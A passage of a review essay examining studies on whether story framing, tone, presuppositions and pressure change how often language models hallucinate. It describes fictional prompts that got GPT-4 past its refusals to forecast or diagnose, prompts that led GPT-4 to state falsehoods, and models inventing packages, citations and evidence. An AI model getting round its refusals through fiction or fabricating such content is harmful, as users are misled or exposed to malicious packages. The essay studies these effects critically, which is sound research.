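HaluEval also contains material for a better test. Li and colleagues collected ChatGPT's ordinary answers to 5,000 user requests and had people mark the hallucinations, which appeared in 977 answers. Sui and colleagues left this set out to compare dialogue with dialogue. Asked for the oldest photo of a cat, ChatGPT described a daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon", supposedly taken by Antoine Claudet in 1840, with the cat sitting on a table and looking into the camera. This answer is clearly fabricated and full of vivid detail, but hardly anything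 happens in it, so a story classifier might not give it a high score.

### Which way the influence runs

The study measured finished texts and never varied a prompt, so it cannot show the effect of a story-like prompt. If a current chatbot's wrong answers were more story-like than its right ones, the story form might be the cause, because a story needs names, places and motives that the model lacks. But a model that lacks the facts for a direct answer may also fill the space with people and events, which would make the answer read like a story regardless of the prompt. Length could also produce the pattern, since longer replies have room for more events and more errors.

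Asking for plain answers would reduce hallucination if the story form caused it, but if the stories only fill gaps in knowledge, the model might invent something shorter instead. The regression cannot distinguish these two explanations because narrativity is its only predictor. It would need at least two more, the length of each reply and the number of first-person pronouns. Experiments that change the requested form, as Park and colleagues did with news articles, are better suited to the question.

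### Confabulation as a resource

Sui and colleagues meant their finding as a defence of hallucination, which they prefer to call confabulation. In psychiatry, confabulation means producing false memories without intending to deceive. They define it as an impulse to arrange the available information into a consistent story, even when there isn't enough information to do so.

Their argument starts from the uses of stories, which help people follow complicated arguments, keep their picture of the world consistent and, in medicine, come to terms with illness. If hallucinated text shares the features that make stories useful, the tendency to hallucinate may be linked to the ability to write coherent text, and training that removes hallucination could damage that ability. They add that invention can also be useful, for example in designing proteins and suggesting ideas to writers.

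The evidence on coherence is weak. Sui and colleagues used another trained model to score how well each reply fitted its conversation, and found that more story-like replies were more coherent. But narrativity explained very little of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.004), and the difference between FaithDial's two narrativity means raises predicted coherence by less than one point in a hundred. The analysis also does not directly compare the coherence of hallucinated and truthful replies. Sui and colleagues do not claim that narrativity makes text coherent, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people gain more from a story-rich confabulation than from a dry, accurate answer.

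Someone who wants a fact, such as which county a farm was in, seems to have no use for a coherent account that gets it wrong. Coherence may even make matters worse, because readers have less reason to check a smooth story. In BLOG@CACM's *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination*, the computer scientist Ted Selker warns that users charmed by a fluent answer forget that "perfect stories need to be questioned". Sui and colleagues themselves cite research showing that stories often persuade people better than structured arguments do, but this is an advantage only if the story is true.

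Invention is easier to defend when the user wants new ideas, but even then most of it may be worthless. The MIT Press Reader's *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong* distinguishes producing ideas from judging them, and creative work needs both. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models invent 32,400 scientific concepts, tried to separate creative synthesis from groundless fabrication, and placed 4.7% in the creative group. They consider that share large enough to matter, and it persisted across models and subjects, but someone still has to pick those concepts out from the rest.

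Much of this objection does not apply to Sui and colleagues' later work on gaps in historical archives, because there the model is supposed to offer several possibilities instead of asserting one. Its output is then close to invention that the task permits, but an ordinary chatbot answer is not labeled as speculation.

### The word itself

Doctors had argued over the terminology before Sui and colleagues took it up. *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate*, an article on a radiology news site, describes a 2023 exchange about it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Joseph Thornton, a co-author of the opening letter, wrote that confabulations are made up but usually follow logically, and gave invented references as an example. Teva Brender replied that "hallucination" is stigmatizing and that people should stop using it for AI, but had reservations about "confabulation" because it also describes a machine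 in human terms. Another argument for "confabulation" is that a hallucination, in medicine, is a false perception, and a language model perceives nothing.

Those points about courtesy and metaphor are reasonable, but Sui and colleagues go further and define the word to include storytelling. "Polk County", given as a wrong answer to a question about a farm, contains no story, so a term that implies a narrative impulse fits it badly. Anyone who applies that definition to all hallucinations assumes the link that the narrativity scores were supposed to establish.

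### Later tests

Other researchers have cited the finding more often than they have tested it. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that confabulations by language models show higher narrativity, although people wrote most of the hallucinated texts used as evidence for that claim. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the same measurement on current chatbots.

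The closest follow-up is *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, which disabled narrative representations in two small models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. If those representations help a model fill gaps by making things up, disabling them should make it favour truthful text more. On TruthfulQA, a test built from common misconceptions, accuracy rose by 2.8 points in Gemma and 2.5 in Llama, compared with disabling the same number of random features. Neither model changed clearly on BEGIN. FaithDial had the widest narrativity gap in the original study, so an improvement should have been easiest to find there, but Gemma became 2.0 points worse at preferring the faithful reply to the hallucinated one, and Llama showed no clear change.

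## Experiments in which a story frame made answers more accurate

In several experiments, asking for a story raised the share of correct answers, the opposite of what would be expected if storytelling made models less truthful. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current chatbots. The experiments are still useful because they show how a prompt can improve accuracy without reducing fabrication.

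### Forecasts written as scenes

*ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories* (Pham and Cunningham, 2024) compared two ways of asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events in 2022. The tests were run in spring 2023, when both models' training data ended in September 2021. For the Academy Awards of March 2022, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony as the presenter reads the same list and announces the winner. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times on each model, which gave 100 answers per prompt.

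The table shows how often each model named the actual winner.

| Award and winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor (Will Smith) | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Best Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
| Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
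| Best Picture (*CODA*) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

GPT-4 did better with the story prompt in every category, though it still usually missed Best Picture, which had ten nominees instead of five. GPT-3.5 improved substantially in only two categories.

The results for economic figures were weaker. Both models refused every direct request to predict US inflation and unemployment. They gave monthly figures when asked for a scene in which someone looks back on the period, but accuracy depended on the speaker. In scenes where an unnamed economist lectured to undergraduates, GPT-4's inflation figures were mostly wrong. In scenes where Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave a speech, its unemployment figures clustered near the true ones and followed their decline over the year. Its inflation figures in the Powell scenes were closer to consumers' expectations in a University of Michigan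 survey than to actual inflation, and they varied widely, with the middle 90% for October 2021 running from 2.5% to 6.25%.

When the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a true and relevant fact, GPT-4's inflation figures became too low and its unemployment figures became less accurate.

### Refusals and better guesses

Pham and Cunningham offer two explanations. One is that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid predictions, which might amount to financial or medical advice, and that fictional prompts got around this training. In their example, a user reports a headache and blood in the urine. When the user asked directly for a diagnosis, GPT-4 recommended seeing a doctor. When the user asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play about a patient with similar symptoms, the doctor in the scene suggested an infection, kidney stones or cancer. The other explanation, which they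 describe as speculation, is that narrative itself helps a model use what it has learned.

The drop in refusals explains a large part of the gains. When a prompt turns non-answers into answers, as style B did in the earlier example of 100 questions, both right and wrong answers can become more common.

When asked directly who won Best Actor, GPT-3.5 named only Will Smith, the correct answer, in 17 trials, several nominees in 55 and nobody in 28. It never named a wrong actor alone. With the story prompt it named Smith 80 times, so up to 20 stories gave the award to someone else. For Supporting Actor, the story prompt added almost nothing but errors. Correct answers rose from 1 to 2, while the share naming J. K. Simmons, who did not win, rose from 21% to 83%.

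The story prompt seems to have made GPT-4 more accurate when it picked a name, as well as more likely to pick one. When asked directly about Best Actress, it picked Chastain, the correct answer, 13 times, Kristen Stewart 26 times and Olivia Colman 20 times, so it was right in 22% of those trials. In the scenes it was right at least 42% of the time. On Best Actor, it was right in 19 of its 26 single picks when asked directly, and in all 97 when writing scenes.

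The prompts differed in another way that could have caused this. The scene had to end with one winner, while the direct question let the model hedge or list several favourites. A better comparison would have included a direct prompt that asked for exactly one name. The scenes also tended to concentrate the answers on a single nominee, who was only sometimes the winner.

These results do not measure hallucination. A wrong forecast is not a hallucination if the model presents it as a forecast, and a wrong winner in a requested scene about the future is fiction that the user asked for. But a reader who takes the scene as information could be misled, because it shows no sign of the uncertainty that led the same model to decline to answer directly.

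### Whether the models already knew the winners

If the training data included news of the ceremony, the story prompt would have helped the models recall facts instead of predicting them. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking about things that nobody could have predicted from earlier text, including winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in the 2022 US college basketball tournament. Both models failed with both kinds of prompt. This makes it unlikely that the models had general knowledge of 2022, but their training data could still have included a few articles about the Oscars.

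The Best Picture result also suggests that the models were guessing. A model trained on reports of the ceremony would probably have named the winner of the main prize, yet GPT-4 chose *CODA* in only 18% of its scenes. Kotsur's perfect score is harder to explain as a forecast. Both prompts put his name first, although they listed the other four nominees, and all the nominees in the other acting categories, in alphabetical order. This may have made him easier to pick, but it cannot account for the difference between the two prompts.

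In May 2024 Pham and Cunningham repeated the experiment for a revised version of the paper, *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024). By then GPT-4's training data ran to December 2023 and included the results. GPT-4 named *CODA* in every scene it wrote, but in only 2% of its answers to the direct prompt. That prompt still asked which film was "most likely to win", as if the ceremony hadn't happened yet, and this wording apparently kept the model from naming the winner it had learned in training.

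In other tests, the story prompt's advantage was smaller or absent. Both prompts produced the right Best Actor every time on both models, so the story prompt had no room to improve accuracy. On Best Actress, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 52% with the direct prompt to 53% with the story prompt, and GPT-4's rose from 93% to 100%.

The repeat also produced a result closer to hallucination. GPT-4 now had the 2022 inflation figures in its training data, but the Powell scenes still did not state them correctly. Pham and Cunningham suggest that the prompt was ambiguous because there are several measures of inflation. GPT-4 did get unemployment right in every scene. They reported no direct answers to the economic questions this time, so the results don't show whether the story caused the errors.

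### Science problems explained through stories

*Can Stories Help LLMs Reason?* (Sadiri Javadi, Trippas and colleagues, 2025) introduced a different approach, called Story of Thought, that uses the story only as an intermediate step. The model first lists the knowledge relevant to a problem. It then uses analogy, metaphor and gradual disclosure to turn this knowledge into a narrative explanation for a non-expert, which is closer to popular science writing than to fiction. Finally, it answers the question with the explanation in its context.

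Story of Thought, a prompting method that uses a story frame, was tested with eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It raised GPT-4's accuracy from 35% to 49% and that of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, from 40% to 51%. It was the best of the methods tested for six of the eight models, but both of Microsoft's Phi-3 models were more accurate with the plain question.

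Part of the gain came from listing the relevant knowledge. When Sadiri Javadi and colleagues left out the narrative step, Llama 3 70B still scored 49% and GPT-4 scored 41%. Adding the narrative to the list raised the score by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about five questions, across the eight models. The form of the narrative also mattered. When the researchers asked Llama 3 70B for a narrative but named no techniques such as analogy, it scored 45%, compared with 49% for the list alone.

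The narrative made a bigger difference on JEEBench, a set of 515 problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Llama 3 70B scored 0.25 out of 1 with the plain question, 0.26 with the list and 0.45 with the full method. GPT-3.5's score fell slightly, from 0.18 to 0.16.

The GPQA scores are flawed for every method because the correct answer was always the first option. When Sadiri Javadi and colleagues retested six of the models with the correct answer second, Story of Thought's score fell from 51% to 45% for Llama 3 70B and from 38% to 20% for Mistral 7B, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Story of Thought was still the best method for four of the six, so the comparison between methods partly holds, but the original scores were too high for most models.

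In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) had models rewrite coding problems as stories, often fantasy quests, before solving them. Across 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, they report an average relative gain of 18.7% in the share of problems solved, or about 7 percentage points. Stories in unsuitable genres, such as legal or administrative documents, worked less well.

The study's measure, pass@10, counts a problem as solved if at least one of ten programs passes all the tests. Wrong programs don't count against a model if another one passes, so varied attempts can raise the score. The story condition used five retellings of each problem, while the baseline used the same wording ten times with little randomness. Some of the gain may therefore come from trying more approaches. For the eight open models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the stories and chose a type of algorithm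 for each, which may have given the weaker models a hint. When open models wrote the stories, the gains were generally smaller.

In both studies, the story helps the model work on a problem that has a checkable solution. Neither study checked the stories for invented facts or gave credit for answers that admitted ignorance. A method that helps a model solve a chemistry problem may not help it answer a question such as where a farm was if it never learned the answer.

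### Examples that do not exist

Null-shot prompting involves no story, but it also seems to show that encouraging invention can improve answers. In *Null-Shot Prompting*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024) put an instruction before each question telling the model to use the information in an "Examples" section, though the prompt contained no such section. They got the idea from an automatically generated prompt that referred to a missing section and still worked well. Sui and colleagues took the Null-Shot template for their work on historical archives from this paper.

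On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, the instruction raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 43% to 57% and Gemini 1.0 Pro's from 26% to 35%. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suggest that hallucination acts as a kind of creativity that helps models find a route to the answer. A simpler explanation is that mentioning examples prompted the models to write out more of their working. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, also brought GPT-3.5 Turbo to 57%, and combining the two instructions gave no further gain.

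Some of the other improvements came from fewer blank answers. Google's safety filter blocked many replies from PaLM 2, an older Google model, and the null-shot instruction somehow made this rarer. Taveekitworachai and colleagues report the correct and blank answers separately, so the number of wrong ones follows by subtraction. These are the figures for 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test that the models took without any documents:

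| PaLM 2's answers | Plain prompt | Null-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 642 | 687 |
| Wrong | 256 | 285 |
| Blank | 102 | 28 |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 71.5% | 70.7% |

With the null-shot prompt, PaLM 2 gave 45 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones. It answered more often but was no more reliable when it did. The same happened on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it gave about 150 more right answers and 139 more wrong ones.

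Gemini 1.0 Pro showed the opposite effect. Its TriviaQA score fell from 70% to 25% with the null-shot prompt, but 65% of its replies noted that the examples were missing, which earned no credit. If those replies offered no other answer, its wrong answers fell from 24% of the questions to about 8%. The prompt raised PaLM 2's accuracy and sharply lowered Gemini's, even though PaLM 2 gave more false answers with it and Gemini probably gave far fewer.

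## Experiments on wording, tone and what a request takes for granted

Asking for a story changes a request in many ways at once. Other researchers have made smaller changes, such as adding an insult, asking for recent papers instead of influential ones, or mentioning a software package as though it existed, though few of these experiments change only the wording. In several of them, the researchers asked for something that does not exist, which measures fabrication more directly than most of the story experiments do.

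### Early studies

Rawte, Priya and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship between LLM Hallucinations and Prompt Linguistic Nuances*, used 2,500 tweets about *New York Times* news events as prompts for 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Paid workers marked wrong or invented people, places, numbers and acronyms in the output. The researchers scored each prompt for formality with a formula in which nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the score and pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. They scored concreteness by averaging published ratings of how tangible each word's meaning is. Models hallucinated less after more formal prompts, with the reduction mainly in names and places, and less after more concrete prompts, with the reduction mainly in numbers and acronyms. The results for readability were mixed.

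Rawte and colleagues did not rewrite the tweets in different styles, so their formal and informal prompts were about different events. The formal tweets may simply have covered subjects on which the models were more accurate anyway. The paper gives one example of a rewritten prompt. Asked who owned the ships in the Boston Tea Party, a model wrongly answered that British companies did. The rewritten prompt asks which American merchant owned the ship *Dartmouth*, which gives away part of the answer.

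In the same year, Bailey and Casper published 104 prompts, in 18 categories, that made GPT-4 state falsehoods. Some asked it to lie. Others asked it to defend a false claim, which worked only if the claim was obscure enough that GPT-4 didn't recognise it as false, but not so obscure that it declined to comment. In another category, GPT-4 invented quotations on request, such as a line about bravery from the film *How to Train Your Dragon*. OpenAI updated the model during the project, and after that none of the quotation prompts worked. GPT-4 tended to reply that it knew of no such quotation. A prompt's effect can therefore disappear when a model is updated. The collection has no neutral versions of the prompts, so readers can't tell how much the wording contributed.

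### Requests for software that does not exist

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for algorithms that mathematicians have proved impossible, and others named software that did not exist. In one request, a user "on a deadline" needed to load a program's settings with dotenv-vault-lite, a made-up package said to be on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. Of the 17 models, 16 wrote code for it. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. An attacker who registers an invented name like this can get malicious code onto the computer of anyone who runs the command.

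Of the responses, 54% contained hallucinations, 31% refused or pointed out the problem, and 15% gave a sensible answer without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled package name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 similar requests that were possible to fulfill. A model judge graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. It counted a response as a hallucination if the tested model warned that a package might not exist but wrote code for it anyway.

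Dasu and colleagues put each request into one of ten frames. The table shows the share of responses that contained hallucinations.

| Frame | Wording | Requests | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | "For our internal docs, write a short … example" | 23 | 64% |
| Migration | "We're modernizing a service and need to …" | 26 | 63% |
| Set task | "Here's a task: … Write the implementation." | 31 | 61% |
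| Bare command | The task alone | 30 | 58% |
| Tech lead | "My tech lead asked me to …" | 29 | 56% |
| Deadline | "I'm on a deadline and need to …" | 24 | 52% |
| Pair work | "Let's pair on this: … You drive." | 24 | 50% |
| How-to question | "How can I …? Minimal working example." | 21 | 49% |
| Casual question | "Quick question, how do I …?" | 30 | 44% |
| Learner | "I'm learning … and want to …" | 32 | 43% |

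They conclude that models fabricate more when a request sounds like routine work that someone has already approved, and less when it sounds like an open question. Social pressure doesn't seem to explain the differences, because prompts that mentioned a deadline or a tech lead had fabrication rates in the middle of the range.

However, each request appeared in only one frame, so the 23 documentation requests were different from the 32 learner requests. Dasu and colleagues therefore call this part of their study observational. A computer assigned the frames more or less at random, which would even out the differences between requests if each frame had enough of them. With only 20 to 30 per frame, luck still matters a lot, because every model failed on some requests and none failed on others. A frame that happened to get a few extra npm packages would look worse for that reason alone.

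Dasu and colleagues put the gap between the documentation frame and the two lowest frames at 21 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34, but they picked out those frames after seeing the results. Their intervals for the individual frames imply a standard error of about 5 points each, so with ten frames, the highest and lowest would differ by about 17 points on average even if framing had no effect.

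Two observations suggest that the effect is at least partly real. The order of the frames stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the kind of request, such as a fake package or an impossible algorithm. The three frames worded as how-to requests also have the three lowest rates. This pattern would happen by chance once in 120 times, though it was also found after the fact. Testing all 270 requests in all ten frames would settle the question and would take about 46,000 responses, compared with the 6,137 in the study.

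The study also reports that differences between prompts explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. The prompts differed in what they asked for as well as in style, so these figures don't show that style matters twice as much as the choice of model. Models fabricated code for 94% of the requests with nonexistent npm packages but were misled by only 14% of those with a misspelled real package. The gap between frames was much smaller, at 21 points.

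### Claims that a request assumes to be true

A request to load settings with dotenv-vault-lite assumes that the package exists. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested the effect of such assumptions with a better-matched design. They wrote five requests for each of about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge. The first was a neutral question. The second expressed a tentative belief in the claim, and the third treated it as established and usually mentioned evidence for it. The fourth asked for an article or report supporting the claim, and the fifth demanded one with citations.

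Models agreed with the claim more often as the assumption became stronger, whether or not the claim was true. At the strongest level, six models with reasoning turned on failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false claims. Across all five levels, they failed to challenge 26% to 42% on average.

Agreeing with a false claim does not always involve fabrication, so Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported such a claim. In 43% of them, the model selected or misrepresented facts to suit the claim. About 12% contained evidence that the model had made up, almost always in response to the two kinds of writing request. Those two levels supplied half of the sample, so about a quarter of the responses sampled from them contained invented evidence, compared with almost none from the two weaker levels.

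This is fairly good evidence that the form of a request affects fabrication, because the claims at each level came from the same pool. It also fits the high rate for documentation requests in the code study. But the writing requests differ from the questions in more than style. A user who asks for an article supporting a claim wants one side of the argument, and a model that supplies it has followed the instructions. Inventing evidence goes beyond that request, but when a user demands citations that do not exist, the model can only refuse or make them up.

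Strong assumptions also make answers more accurate when the user is right, if they increase agreement with true claims as well as false ones. Tests can hide this advantage. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) points out that most real questions rest on true assumptions, while many benchmarks contain far more false ones than ordinary users' questions do. A model that challenged every assumption would score well on such a benchmark but annoy its users.

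### Recent papers and influential papers

Invented references are a well-known kind of fabrication. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for papers on about a hundred topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then used a program to look for each of the 69,557 references in three scholarly databases. When the prompt asked for what Naser describes as "recent and influential" work, 74.1% of the references failed the check, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models did worse with the first wording, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

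The two prompts ask for different papers, though, so this is not purely an effect of style. One asked for "the most significant recent advances (2020–2025)" and the other for "the most important and influential papers". Famous older papers are cited in thousands of later ones, so their titles appear many times in a model's training data. A paper from 2025 may appear in only a few training documents or none. Naser gives the same explanation. To test the effect of wording, both prompts would have to ask for papers from the same years.

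The instructions also encouraged guessing. They required the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. A model that could produce only five such papers could not follow both instructions.

Most of the references that failed the check were probably real papers with mistakes in their details. The program scored each reference out of 100 for how closely its title, authors and year matched a database entry, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the failures, 58% scored between 65 and 79, and when Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, it found 71 of them. Only 6% of the failures resembled no known paper. Counting the near matches as real would reduce the overall hallucination rate from 42% to 17% of references. Naser gives the lower rates for each model but not for each wording, so the gap between recent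 and influential papers might be smaller on this measure.

Oddly, both wordings also have rates well above the overall 42%. This is probably because the total includes a third kind of prompt, which asked the model to choose from a supplied list of papers, but Naser does not explain the difference.

In Naser's study, no model cited anything in 3,030 responses to prompts that told the models not to cite specific papers. Naser concludes that invented citations are a product of the prompt. The result shows that the models followed the instruction, but it is weak evidence about whether they would invent references when a prompt neither requests nor forbids them.

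### Politeness, flattery and threats

Most studies of tone measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put short phrases before 570 questions from MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects. The rude phrases include "If you're not completely clueless, answer this". The threatening ones tell the model it will be destroyed if it gets the question wrong, and the flattering ones call it the greatest invention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs, for five of the seven tones.

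| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Neutral | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 70.9 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Changing the tone shifted scores by about two points or less for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 11 to 12 points for the two smaller models, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. No tone was best for all four models. Threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its highest score and GPT-5 nano its lowest, while flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score the most.

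An earlier result from the same researchers also weakened when they repeated the experiment. In 2025 they found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of 50 questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. In February 2026 the figures were 82.6% and 82.2%.

These experiments provide little evidence about hallucination. The prompt required a single-letter reply, so the models could not invent a detail or reply "I don't know" without breaking the instructions. Any reply without a correct letter, which would include a refusal, lowered the score. Dobariya and Kumar suspect that GPT-5 nano treats threats as possible violations of its safety rules, but they don't report how many of its lost points came from refusals and how many from wrong answers.

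*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) tested three other models on six subjects and also found that the effects of tone depended on the model and the subject. Rude prompts lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout in some humanities subjects, but tone made no statistically significant difference for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the researchers pooled the subjects, the effects shrank substantially for every model. Someone who asks a chatbot about many things probably has little to gain from being polite or rude.

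### Pressing a model to read what is not there

Experiments with images come closer to measuring fabrication. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, so researchers can ask them to read something that a picture does not show. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, made 600 artificial images with a crucial detail missing, such as a name badge with illegible text or a clock whose time nobody could tell. They then asked three small models about each image at five levels of pressure. For the badge, the levels were:

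1. a yes-or-no question about whether the name is clearly visible
2. a polite request to "attempt to transcribe" it
3. an instruction to transcribe it accurately
4. a statement that the model is "required" to provide it
5. an order to provide it immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation"

Any specific name or time counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate rose sharply from the first level to the second in all three models, but later fell in each of them, between levels 2 and 3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, levels 3 and 4 for Qwen2-VL-7B, and levels 4 and 5 for MiniCPM-V 2.6. Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful language can trigger the refusals that developers train into models to protect against abuse.

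One of their examples supports this. At level 3, a model read an illegible badge as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC". At level 5, it refused to give the name because doing so might compromise someone's privacy. The study counts this as a correct answer, although the model still hadn't said that the name was illegible. Harsher prompts can therefore reduce the measured hallucination rate without making a model better at recognising what it cannot see.

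The jump between the first two levels comes from a change in the task, not from tone. Level 1 prompts ask whether a name is visible, so "no" is a complete answer and the model has nothing to invent. Level 2 prompts ask for the name itself. The task stays roughly the same only across levels 2 to 5, where the results don't follow a single pattern. In the published examples, the level 5 prompt for a clock mistakenly asks for the "name" on it instead of the time.

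The same group extended the experiment to nine models and 800 images, and the results again varied widely. These are some of the rates that Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, report, as a share of all responses:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 5 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.6% | 63.8% | Much higher under strong pressure |
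| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.1% | 41.8% | Much higher under strong pressure |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.1–14.6% | 14.1–14.6% | Flat at all five levels |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.5% | 0.1% | Peak of 13.5% at level 3 |

In this version, 200 of the images leave out an object that the scene suggests, such as the microphone of someone giving a speech. The stronger prompts for these images also change the rules for answering. Level 4 tells the model to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain, and level 5 tells it to mark the object as present unless it is completely sure the object is absent. A model that answers "present" because of a slight doubt is following the prompt, but the study counts this as hallucination caused by tone.

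The exact figures are also somewhat uncertain. The paper gives InternVL2.5-8B's average hallucination rate as 3.42% in the text but 14.40% in a table, and the table's figure fits the rates for the separate levels. An automated check also found that 83 of the 800 images did not clearly meet the design, for instance because part of a time was still readable. Even so, these two studies are enough to reject the idea that more pressure always produces more fabrication.

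### Combining the periodic table with tarot

In *Triggering Hallucinations in LLMs*, Sato (2025) tried to cause hallucination with prompts that combined unrelated ideas. One prompt asked how to begin developing a scientific prediction method that fuses the periodic table with tarot cards. A control prompt of almost the same length expressed interest in both subjects and asked for their similarities and differences. OpenAI's o3 scored the answers from 0 (entirely factual) to 10 ("pure hallucination or speculation").

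Answers to the fusion prompt scored significantly higher than answers to the control. GPT-4o's answer described the idea as fascinating and received a typical score of 7. DeepSeek-R1's answer, which suggested matching chemical elements to tarot cards by atomic number, received a 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer included the objection that science does not recognise tarot as a way of predicting anything, and scored 2 or 3.

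The evidence is very limited. Sato collected three answers to the fusion prompt from each of six models and had o3 score each answer five times, then treated the scores as 15 separate observations per model. Scoring the same answer again shows how consistent o3 is as a judge, but adds no information about the model being tested. The control condition had only two answers.

The scale is a bigger problem, because it treats speculation as hallucination. The user asked for help inventing a new system, so pairing hydrogen with the Fool card is a hallucination only if the model claims that the pairing has real predictive power. Sato's third prompt also suggests that combining distant ideas does not by itself increase hallucination. That prompt was about the technical side of using aperiodic tilings (patterns that never repeat) in traditional crafts, and the answers scored even lower for hallucination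 than the control. The tarot prompt differs because it assumes that a scientific method of this kind is possible, so the experiment may be better understood as another test of false assumptions.

### When trivial changes alter the answer

All these comparisons face the same difficulty, which is that almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, a paper presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, measured how often this happens. They tested 16 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, varying details of the prompt that should make no difference, such as the order of the options. They call the result prompt multiplicity, meaning that prompts with similar overall accuracy produce different answers to individual questions. Their main measure, ambiguity, is

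ambiguity = questions with at least two different answers across the prompt variants ÷ all questions

These are the results for GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model. The figure after the ± sign shows how much accuracy varied between prompts.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 20.1% ± 1.3 | 22.9% |
| Wiki-FACTOR (facts from Wikipedia) | 45.7% ± 1.4 | 42.0% |
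| Med-HALT (medical questions) | 29.0% ± 0.4 | 52.3% |

Accuracy on the medical questions hardly changed, even though the model gave different answers to more than half of them. Gains and losses can cancel out, so if a new prompt turns 100 right answers into wrong ones and 100 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same. Some of the changes were also from one wrong answer to another, and these count toward ambiguity but don't affect accuracy.

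Ganesh and colleagues use this measure to separate inconsistent errors from consistent ones. In one Med-HALT question, about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B picked different drugs depending on the order of the options. The version trained to follow instructions kept choosing tetracycline, which is risky in pregnancy. Rewording the question would reveal only the inconsistent kind of error. Such errors were common on Med-HALT, while the errors on TruthfulQA were mostly consistent.

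The study is a limited guide to chatbots because it used only multiple-choice questions and the models did not write their answers. Instead, the researchers calculated which option each model gave the highest probability. Models that write whole paragraphs may be more or less sensitive to trivial changes. Ambiguity also tends to grow with the number of variants, since each new one is another chance for the answer to change.

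Even with these limits, the findings are another reason not to judge a prompt style by single examples. If a model answers a question correctly when it is asked plainly but wrongly when it is set in a story, a trivial change such as reordering the options might have had the same effect. The stable averages in the table suggest that averaging over many questions removes much of this noise.

A style is broader than any one prompt. "Tell me the story of" and "Write a dramatic account of" are both story-like, but they may lead to different hallucination rates. If researchers test only one prompt from each style, they cannot tell whether a difference comes from the style or from the particular wording. Testing the same prompts on more questions measures their hallucination rates more precisely, but doesn't solve this problem.

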